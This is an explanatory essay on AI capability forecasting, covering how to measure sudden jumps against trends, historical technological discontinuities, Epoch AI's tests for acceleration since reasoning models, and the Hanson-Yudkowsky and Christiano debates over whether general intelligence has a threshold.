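# Capability thresholds and sudden jumps in AI progress: how forecasters judge whether a field will lag or leap

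## What jumps, thresholds and transfer are

AI forecasting tries to estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Much of it now concerns general models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which developers train for many kinds of task. The older approach is to build a specialised system for each field. General models already write software and solve hard mathematics, but they are not equally good at everything. Forecasters therefore often have to judge whether a particular field will improve gradually along its own trend, stay behind the others, or improve suddenly once general models pass some level of ability. The answer depends largely on whether success across many fields comes from one shared ability or from separate work on each.

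The way developers train general models leaves both possibilities open. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable. The model uses the same numbers to predict proofs, recipes and court judgments. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Somebody has to choose these tasks and build the graders, and some fields get far more of this work than others.

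Researchers track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), run by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one capability score per model. It used 39 benchmarks when Epoch AI published the post *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Another common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

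### The terms, with an invented example

Suppose an archive wants AI to transcribe eighteenth-century parish registers, and a benchmark measures the percentage of words the best available model gets right. The scores, taken every six months, are 40, 44, 48 and 52. If the trend continued, the next score would be 56, but the next model scores 76.

That is a jump, or discontinuity, meaning an improvement that puts a measure well above its earlier trend. Twenty points above trend could be a month's progress on one benchmark and a decade's on another, so forecasters convert the gap into time. The register score had been rising by eight points a year, so this twenty-point jump equals two and a half years of earlier progress. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, uses the same unit in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*.

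The scores after a jump matter as much as the jump itself. If they are 80, 84 and 88, progress has returned to its old speed and the jump was a level shift, a one-off step up in the trend. A slope change is a lasting change in the trend's speed. If the scores had instead gone from 52 to 60, 68 and 76, the pace would have doubled without any single result looking very strange. In this example, both paths reach 92 after two and a half years. A jump and a slope change can also happen together, and it takes several more models to find out whether they have.

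A threshold is a level of some underlying quantity past which a small further increase causes a much larger effect. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has long used the first nuclear reactor as his model case. His *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes how physicists in Chicago stacked layers of graphite and uranium in 1942. The outcome depended on k, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. Below k = 1 a chain reaction dies out, and above it the reaction grows. After a thousand rounds, activity falls to less than one twenty-thousandth of its original level if k = 0.99, but rises to about twenty thousand times that level if k = 1.01. Enrico Fermi calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between layers 56 and 57, although layer 57 differed from the other layers only in its position.

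A jump is only weak evidence of a threshold. The register-reading model may have jumped because its developer bought a large collection of transcribed registers. Crossing a threshold doesn't guarantee a jump either, since a pile just above k = 1 heats up slowly.

Transfer is improvement in one field that comes from training or progress in another. For example, a model trained on parish registers might also get better at reading ships' logs. A field's lag or lead is the amount of time it is behind or ahead of what general capability predicts. General capability here means the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models across many tests. If today's best model reads registers only as well as the best model of fourteen months ago should have, given the older model's general capability, then register reading has a lag of fourteen months.

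### Three claims that people run together

Someone who expects a sudden leap in AI may mean that a measured score will jump, that practical usefulness will jump while the score rises smoothly, or that improvement will spread from one field to many. Each of these predictions can come true without the other two.

Suppose the archive may publish a transcript unchecked only if the model gets at least 98% of words right. Below that threshold, a clerk types the page from scratch, which takes twenty minutes. When the model's score jumps from 52 to 76, it still falls short of the threshold, so the clerk still types every page. And if the developer got the gain by buying transcribed registers, it may not transfer to ships' logs.

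Some years later, the score rises from 96.5 to 98 in half-point steps, with no visible jump on the chart. The last step cuts the clerk's time per page from twenty minutes to nothing because it crosses the threshold set by the archive's rule. A forecaster who studied only the model would miss that threshold.

Transfer can happen without a jump. The developer might train only on registers and see scores on ships' logs, tax rolls and doctors' notes each rise by a point. Those scores were already rising about that fast because of earlier training of the same sort. Every field gains from the work on registers, but no score departs from its trend and no office changes how it operates.

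The distinction matters because people often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. A sharp bend in one benchmark is not evidence of transfer, and what people can use a model for may change suddenly even when the curve is smooth. Anyone predicting that many fields will leap together needs evidence both that a leap will happen and that it will spread across fields, and each of the two best-known precedents provides only one of these.

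### Go and language

AlphaGo, a program by Google's laboratory DeepMind, mastered the board game Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself (Yudkowsky, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*). Yudkowsky estimates that Go programs took about two years to go from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that playing against them was pointless. Progress in a single field is rarely more sudden than this. But AlphaGo could only play Go. DeepMind later used the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi, but had to train the program afresh for each game, because its skill at one didn't transfer to the others.

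With language models, by contrast, a general method overtook specialised ones. Researchers used to build separate systems for translating, summarising or answering questions about a text. Then models trained only to predict the next token in loosely curated web text began to beat those systems on many of these tasks at once. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, combined a simple standard design with a great deal of computing power and beat more specialised algorithms even without fine-tuning (extra training on the task in question).

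Epoch AI describes this contrast as two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, each needing its own work, and models improve at everything because customers want everything and developers pay for it. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the forecasts differ. A small field with few customers and no specialised training data would improve with the rest in a deep world, but in a contingent world it would lag until somebody paid for the work.

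Today's general models descend from language models, which is a reason to expect transfer, meaning that skill in one field carries into others. But reinforcement learning on tasks chosen by developers is closer to AlphaGo's training than to predicting web text. The more of a model's ability comes from that stage, the less safely a forecaster can assume transfer.

### The dispute since 2008

The argument about sudden leaps is older than both precedents. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts as a book. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities extremely fast.

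Yudkowsky held that an AI working on its own design would make flat progress below a certain threshold and explosive progress above it. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains the mechanism using bonds. Returns on a constant investment grow linearly, y = mt, where t is time and m is the rate of return. If the returns are reinvested, growth is proportional to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential curve of compound interest. An AI that improves its own ability to make improvements creates this kind of feedback loop, and Yudkowsky thought the loop would either fizzle out or run away, with little chance of anything in between. He also writes in the same post that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence itself, which is a separate idea that doesn't depend on self-improvement.

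Hanson replied that dozens of factors normally speed one another up, and that together they usually produce steady exponential growth, with rare shifts to a faster rate. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use such tools to build better tools, then repeat the process. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a big community of builders and users.

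Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counted as "fast." Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week. Yudkowsky answered that it might take some years to bring an AI to the critical point, and that his argument would hold just as well if the explosion then lasted two years. A forecaster could accept this slower version while rejecting the idea of such growth in a week.

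AlphaGo's early successes reopened the debate. In *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson replied that a Go program has the scope of an ordinary product, and single products sometimes improve in large jumps. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software with near-human competence at almost every mental task that matters to an economy, would have a scope more like a nation's, and nations grow much more steadily than firms because they combine so many separate activities. After AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky pointed out that the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result, even though accumulated knowledge of that sort was supposed to keep AI progress slow. He granted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI, and admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

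AlphaGo Zero counts against the idea that expertise in a field must accumulate slowly, at least in a closed game where a program can generate its own practice. It is poor evidence about whether ability spreads to other fields, and Hanson's argument rested mainly on breadth.

*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) later separated two hypotheses that the phrase "hard takeoff" tends to blur. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence*, an entry in an online reference wiki, defines the first as a run of mostly inconsequential systems followed by a sudden jump to extremely capable ones. Its companion entry, *Explosive aftermath*, defines the second as extremely rapid improvement to superintelligence once the first highly capable system exists. Either could happen alone. AI might reach human level in small steps and then improve extremely rapidly, or jump to human level and then keep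 improving at an ordinary pace. Yudkowsky's compound-interest argument mainly concerns the aftermath, while the chimpanzee comparison concerns emergence.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described alternatives to sudden emergence in an interview (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). In what he calls smooth expansion, AI systems can do more human tasks each year, and individual systems gradually become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most of it. Garfinkel also takes seriously a view he attributes to his colleague Eric Drexler, that specialised systems could keep doing most of the work, since specialists often outperform generalists.

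For someone forecasting a single field a year or two ahead, emergence is usually the more pressing of Garfinkel's two questions. If AI becomes able to do the field's tasks a few at a time, forecasters can use past trends as a guide. Garfinkel gives the example of computers, which nobody expects to be 10,000 times faster tomorrow. But forecasters may get very little warning from the field's history if the ability arrives all at once.

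## Measuring a jump and finding how often jumps occur

How often abilities arrive all at once is partly a question of historical fact, but answering it takes an agreed way to measure a jump. The conversion from points into time that sized the parish-register jump works for any measure with a trend, taking the predicted value from the earlier trend on the same date:

jump in years = (new value − predicted value) ÷ yearly rate

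Suppose a capability scale has been rising by 14 points a year, and a new model scores 174 when the trend predicts 166. The model is 8 points above the trend, which equals about seven months of progress at that rate (8/14 of a year).

The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the models that set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, then extended it. The line reached just under 168 on 9 November 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The model scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, which put it about six points, or five months, ahead of the trend. Epoch AI had also published a range with a 90% chance of containing the next record-setting model's score. For that date the range ran from about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the very top. Roughly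 one model in twenty should score that high or higher even if the trend hasn't changed. Bogaart and colleagues call the score notable but "just one data point", which seems right.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates the jump slightly differently. In its example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The 200 new units are worth 100 years of progress at that rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The formula above gives the same answer if the trend line runs through the last record: the predicted value is 610, and the 190 units above it are worth 95 years. Both methods account for the time since the last record, so if a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress in a day, the jump is zero.

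### Choices that change the answer

The arithmetic is easy, but the trend is partly the forecaster's choice.

The size of a jump depends partly on the scale used to measure it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated a time horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 followed five days later, at 289 minutes. These figures are in the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Measured in minutes, the horizon had been growing by about 133 a year, which puts Opus 4.5 eleven months ahead of that trend. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the horizon had been doubling about every five and a half months, and Opus 4.5 was only a little over four months ahead.

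The logarithmic answer is better here because time horizons have grown by a fairly steady multiple rather than by a steady number of minutes. Neither answer is very reliable, though, because METR's range for Opus 4.5 ran from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours. Its true time horizon could be shorter than METR's estimate for the model that Opus 4.5 beat.

The measured size of a jump also depends on where the trend line starts. A single straight line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 rises by only 11 points a year, because it averages a slow period with a fast one. Measured against that line, Fable 5.2's jump is seven months rather than five. The effect is larger for land speed records. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found no jump of more than ten years when it treated their whole history as one linear trend. When it split the records into several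 shorter trends, it found four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

The size of a jump also depends on which models are included in the trend. Epoch AI's line uses only models that set a record on release. Claude Fable 5 was half a point above that line, or about two weeks ahead. The index also lists six other models from June 2026, most of them smaller or cheaper, with an average score of about 150. Fable 5 scored nearly 13 points above that average, which someone might mistake for a leap.

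### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts used this method to look for jumps across the history of technology, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 trends (the project's summary tables count 38). The group called a jump "large" if it equalled at least a hundred years of earlier progress, and "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Of another 53 events with smaller or less robust jumps, five produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years, and in the other 48 cases the earlier trend was too noisy or sparse for the departure to be clearly remarkable.

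Seven of the ten large, robust events were these:

| Event | Measure | Change | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 m to 62.5 m | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Over a week by ship; 98 words in 16 hours by cable | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passenger crossing | About four times the fastest liner | 351 |
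| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest suspension span | 564 m to over 1,060 m | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight, relative to TNT | About 2 to about 4,500 | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 14 hours to 24 minutes, Moscow to New York | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | About 30 K to over 90 K | 140 |

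Some of these figures depend heavily on which curve is fitted to past progress. In *Description vs simulated prediction*, Korzekwa (2020) calculates the bridge's jump in two ways. The record span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 in 1929, and the new bridge beat it by more than 500 metres. That is a jump of about 130 years if the record was growing linearly, at 3.8 metres a year, but only about 55 years, too few to count as large, if it was growing exponentially, at 1.1% a year. The choice of curve matters even more for the SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. The ship was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But those warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that heads for infinity at a fixed date, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

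The flight and the missile are probably the most useful cases for a forecaster, because the technology behind each had been improving step by step. Aeroplanes got faster every few years after 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour. Grace estimates that if it had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By 1919 aeroplanes had the range, and sixteen years of gains in speed affected the record all at once.

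Physics made the missile's jump in speed unavoidable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross an ocean it must start out at high speed, roughly 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic route. Aeroplanes were far slower. Rockets had been improving faster than aeroplanes, and whenever they first reached intercontinental range, they were bound to beat the speed record by a margin equal to centuries of progress at the earlier rate. Grace points out that someone watching both trends could plausibly have predicted this. A chart of transatlantic speeds alone gave no sign of the jump, because it depended on when rockets reached the necessary range.

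Nuclear weapons fit the popular picture of a breakthrough better. They drew on a newly discovered source of energy, needed a critical mass of material, and came from a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The Paris Gun, another of the ten, had more to do with demand. Germany built it in the First World War to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. Its shells rose about 25 miles, while the previous known record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth having.

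A technology's fame is a poor guide to whether it caused a jump. AI Impacts found no jump in American syphilis deaths or cases from penicillin. The drug seems to have been not much more effective than its predecessor, though it was far less unpleasant to take.

In superconductors, a jump coincided with a change in slope. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and after 1987 it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace counted sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should think fast progress in the following years is more likely.

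### What base rate the history supports

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, using a bounty, questions on Facebook and Quora, and image searches for graphs with abrupt bends. Its researchers then pursued the ones for which they could find data. Of the 38 trends, 32% had at least one large, robust jump. Because the selection favored trends with jumps, AI Impacts treats that figure as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The true rate could still be higher, since the researchers covered only part of some trends' histories and may have missed jumps.

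They also excluded any data point with fewer than two earlier ones, because a single earlier point doesn't make a trend. This rules out the first measurement of any kind, but a new technology can still count if older ones were measured the same way. The first Atlantic telegraph cable counts because ships had been carrying messages across the ocean for centuries. The first score on a new AI benchmark can't be a jump by this method, so the base rate gives no information about abilities that nobody had measured before.

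On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or one per thousand years. This rate needs even more careful interpretation because some of the trends go back millennia with very few data points, which lowers the average. AI Impacts also counted per data point and found that 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps.

The two rates give very different chances of a large jump in AI. Thirteen models set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026. The chance of at least one large jump in that time is about 0.2% at a rate of 0.1% a year, but about 17% at 1.4% per data point. A large jump on this index would be implausibly large anyway, because a century of progress at 14 points a year is 1,400 points, almost thirty times the distance from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2.

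Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid the selection problem. Sempere, a forecaster, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, read up on each one, and judged whether it had ever jumped. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the technologies, and guessed that a closer look would confirm about a third of those, or roughly 10% of all the technologies after rounding up. Multiplying this by a 1% yearly chance for technologies that do jump gives about 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure.

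The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Sempere's yearly chance depends on the starting date. He got 1% by counting from 1750, or from the technology's birth if later, and leaving out printing. Counting from the first mention of each technology gives about 0.1%, before adjusting for technologies that never jump. His discount for false positives has some support. According to a reply to the post from AI Impacts' side, the two lists shared eight technologies. Sempere had marked seven as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three.

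Another reader objected to measuring jumps at all, arguing that ship sizes may have grown smoothly for European shipbuilders, but that didn't help Tokugawa Japan when the ships appeared. This is a fair point about consequences and a reason not to be reassured by a smooth chart, but it doesn't help anyone predict the next score.

AI Impacts looked at two AI trends. Ratings of the best chess program followed a smooth trend from 1984 to 2018, and the 2008 rating stands out because it was four years ahead. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, was a few years ahead of a very short trend. Neither jump reached the ten-year cut-off. But a four-year jump would be a huge surprise to someone forecasting AI a year or two ahead, and AI Impacts didn't record surprises of that size.

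Very large jumps happen, but the historical record suggests they are uncommon, even in trends that people picked because they looked jumpy. The type of measure also seems to matter. Product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years' progress per trend, against 0.7 for other measures. An overall capability index resembles ship size less than a score for one narrow skill does, so ship-size records are a poor model for the index.

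For jumps measured in months, AI's own record is more relevant, though short. None of the thirteen record-setting models was more than about six weeks ahead of Epoch AI's line. Epoch AI fitted the line to those same models, which makes it look somewhat more accurate than it is, but Fable 5.2's five-month jump is still unusual.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Detecting a change in slope requires a different test from measuring a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether AI progress had recently sped up. The main suspected cause was reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

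Epoch AI used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, one built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. To put models that had taken different mathematics tests on one scale, Epoch AI assumed that a model answers a question correctly with probability σ(a(θ − b)). In this formula, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Epoch AI fitted a variant of the formula to the WeirdML results.

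Next it took eight candidate curves. The simplest was one straight line, y = a + bt, where t is time. Another was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allows both a level shift and a slope change. A third was a line that could bend once, at whatever date fitted best, or stay straight. The other five could curve upward: a line with an added logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at the date t₀.

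A flexible curve can fit the past well and still be useless for forecasting, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For its capabilities index, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and checked the predictions against later scores. It then repeated this, adding one observation at a time. It had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit. It also tested whether leaving out a single model, or a block of days, would change which curve ranked first. The procedure imitates forecasting imperfectly, because nobody in June 2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models that didn't exist yet.

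On three of the four measures, the two separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher, and their trend was roughly two to three times as steep. Several upward curves also did well on individual measures, so the evidence for acceleration is much stronger than for any particular shape.

In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the trend line for non-reasoning models rises by about 6 points a year and stood at 132.6 when o1-mini came out. The line for reasoning models starts at 137.3. By the formula at the start of this section, the step equaled about nine months of progress at the old pace, and the slope then more than doubled. But o1-mini's score of 136.6 fell within the 90% range around the older trend, so that model alone wasn't enough to show that anything had changed.

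An earlier Epoch AI analysis shows how much the choice of curve affects the estimated date of a speed-up. Epoch AI fitted two lines that had to meet and found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. The 90% range for the date, March 2023 to August 2024, fell entirely before the first reasoning model. This may be partly because lines that have to meet can't show a sudden jump, so the best fit is a bend that starts too early. The range for the size of the speed-up was also wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

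WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line predicted its scores best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. Its other explanation is that WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

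Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check millions of answers cheaply, for example by running a program's tests. Nobody can grade a negotiating strategy or a history essay that way, and progress in fields like those may not have sped up nearly as much.

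WeirdML complicates this explanation, because a computer can check its answers too. If its smooth trend is real, easy checking isn't enough to produce acceleration, and it matters more whether developers train for the particular kind of work. That would support the view that success across fields comes from separate effort on each. But WeirdML has so little early data that it is only weak evidence. It is safer for a forecaster to find out whether developers train on tasks like those in the field before assuming that progress there has accelerated too.

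### Errors that create false jumps

The easiest error to fix is mistaking steady progress over a long gap between releases for a jump. If the best score rises by 14 points a year and no new record appears for ten months, the next record should be about 12 points higher to stay on trend. Plotting scores by release date instead of model order keeps this increase from looking like a leap.

Changes in how often developers release models are harder to spot. Suppose developers improve their models at a constant pace but release them only every six months. The best public model is then three months out of date on average. If they switch to monthly releases, the average delay falls to two weeks, and the public record gains two and a half months of progress only because the schedule changed. Epoch AI guarded against this by running its tests on several versions of the data, including one that filled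 in the days between records with a sloping line. Its main conclusions held in all of them.

Saturation can make a small gain look like a large jump. Suppose the best score on an old benchmark has slowed to one point a year because only the hardest or faultiest questions are left. The trend predicts 97% and a new model gets 99%. By the formula, the model is two years ahead, though it answered only two more questions in a hundred correctly than predicted. Saturation can also hide a real jump, because a much better model has little room to score higher. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* gives this difficulty in telling leading models apart as the reason for combining many benchmarks into one index.

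Sometimes the test changes. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes how the estimated pace rose considerably after METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The new estimate may well be better, because a test with few long tasks can't measure long horizons accurately. But plotting old models' scores from the old version beside new models' scores from the new one could make a change in the test look like progress. Even a small revision matters when the jump is small. Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind its index in autumn 2026, which moved the stronger models' scores by about one point on average. One point is nearly a month of progress, and Fable 5.2 was only about five months ahead.

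A baseline drawn from one developer can mislead in a similar way. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview against a line through eight of its own earlier models, according to a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anthropic also used its own version of the capabilities index, which its *System Card* (2026) distinguishes from the public one, so the two sets of scores shouldn't be plotted on the same chart.

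Public scores for Claude Fable 5 show how large the error can be. Anthropic's previous best model on the public index was Claude Opus 4.8, at 157.7, and the company's models had been improving by about 14 points a year. Fable 5 came out twelve days later and scored 162.5, which was three and a half months ahead of Anthropic's trend but two weeks ahead of the trend for all developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 161.7 in April, so most of the apparent jump was Anthropic catching up.

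## Weighing the arguments that general intelligence has a threshold

A low base rate for large jumps matters less if intelligence is a special case, as nuclear fission was among explosives. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) began collecting reasons to think it is, because she felt years of argument had changed hardly anyone's mind. None of the eleven arguments on the resulting AI Impacts page convinced the group that a large jump near AGI is more likely than the base rate suggests, though the group called the question open. Grace wrote that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the question disagreed with her.

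In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*, an influential case for gradual progress. "Takeoff" means the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished thing, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly capable AI would already transform economies and armies, so the large effects should begin early and build up over some years. He calls this takeoff "slow", meaning that world output would double within a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that is much faster than recent growth, at which doubling takes more than twenty years.

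Yudkowsky answers that an almost-critical nuclear pile did exist in Chicago, about an hour before the critical one. So even if a slightly worse version always comes first, it may give no useful warning. Whether it does depends on how much smaller its effects are than those of the finished system, and each of the following five arguments gives a reason to think they are much smaller.

### Humans and chimpanzees

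Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares give their current version in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. Their answer to the title is "Probably." The argument runs:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. The human brain has some different wiring, a more developed prefrontal cortex and three or four times the size, but no special module for engineering.
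2. Our ancestors' brains grew in small steps.
3. Humans have gone to the moon, and chimpanzees can do nothing comparable.
4. So at some point a modest amount of extra or better brain had an enormous effect, and the same can probably happen with AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what made the difference. It might have been communication, abstract concepts, or several abilities that all had to become good enough. They accept that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, since AI models have had some ability in both from the start. They also say their main thesis, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on a threshold, which would only leave less time to act.

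If size alone were enough to cross the threshold, AI should have crossed it by now. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That 1,200-fold increase, in about four years, equals five or six successive enlargements like the one from chimpanzee to human brains. But parameters are a poor stand-in for brain tissue, and Yudkowsky warned against treating size alone as the explanation in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He took the growth of our ancestors' brains as a sign that larger brains had become more worth having, presumably because their wiring had improved.

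Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to pass on culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at all three, but evolution was unlikely to produce those changes until circumstances made them advantageous. Evolution gradually improves the traits it selects for, but other traits can improve very suddenly. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so usefulness should rise more steadily.

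Culture may also account for much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. According to *Chimpanzee material culture*, human foragers and chimpanzees differ surprisingly little in their technology for getting food. Humans lived by foraging for most of our species' history, and they reached the moon after accumulating knowledge for thousands of years, without growing larger brains. AI Impacts likewise doubts that individual superiority explains human success better than sharing knowledge in groups does.

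But culture could have a threshold of its own. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately learners copy skills. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p and then teaches one other person, the skill reaches 1/(1 − p) people on average, counting its inventor. That is 10 people at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A slightly better memory could therefore let a group's knowledge build up instead of repeatedly dying out.

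Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. He gives a 40% probability to advanced culture being of little use without near-human abilities of other kinds, 45% to evolution not selecting for it directly, and 15% to it being too complex for them. Only the second explanation clearly favours Christiano. Ngo also doubts that developers will find every simple improvement, since the field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Developers may also train AI on whatever they can easily measure and hope that the skills generalise, which would put them in a similar position to evolution. A reader of his post objected that even clumsy developers would make steady progress if they kept judging systems by how useful they were.

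The chimpanzee comparison shows that small changes to a mind can have very broad effects. It is much weaker evidence that AI developers will come across such a change suddenly, because it is a single case and evolution wasn't selecting for what developers are trying to build. AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if individual humans were radically better than apes at abilities evolution had plausibly been selecting for. A more direct test would use groups of AI agents that learn from one another. If a small gain in accuracy made their shared knowledge accumulate instead of decay, the human precedent would look much more relevant.

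### One simple algorithm

Intelligence may rest on a simple idea that nobody has found yet. Simple things take few steps to invent, possibly one, and if the idea is also extremely valuable, that step will be large. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the extreme case, in which one insight turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into true intelligence and AI jumps directly from far below human level to human level or beyond.

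The hope that intelligence is simple has some support. Intelligence evolved fairly quickly, and some people suspect that the kinds of thinking needed to play Go would be enough for many other kinds of intellectual work.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky imagines creatures that evolve arithmetic one special case at a time, first adding 5, then adding 6 to odd numbers. Eventually the special cases cover almost everything they meet, and general addition would bring no further advantage. Each new sum requires another adaptation, whereas a creature that understood addition would be able to do them all. If AI developers have been collecting special cases, finding the general rule would improve many fields at once.

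AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. The argument therefore holds only if intelligence is unusually simple even for an invention, and if simple inventions have caused jumps that historical searches missed. It may also be too late for this kind of leap. If deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is already the simple idea, what remains is mostly adding computing power and making adjustments, which developers can do gradually.

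Recent breakthroughs have been important but not on the scale the argument requires. The transformer, the 2017 neural-network design behind today's language models, made AI far more useful in practice, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that researchers can draw graphs on which it beats rival designs only modestly. Reasoning models brought a gain equal to about nine months of progress, far smaller than a leap from far below human ability to human level.

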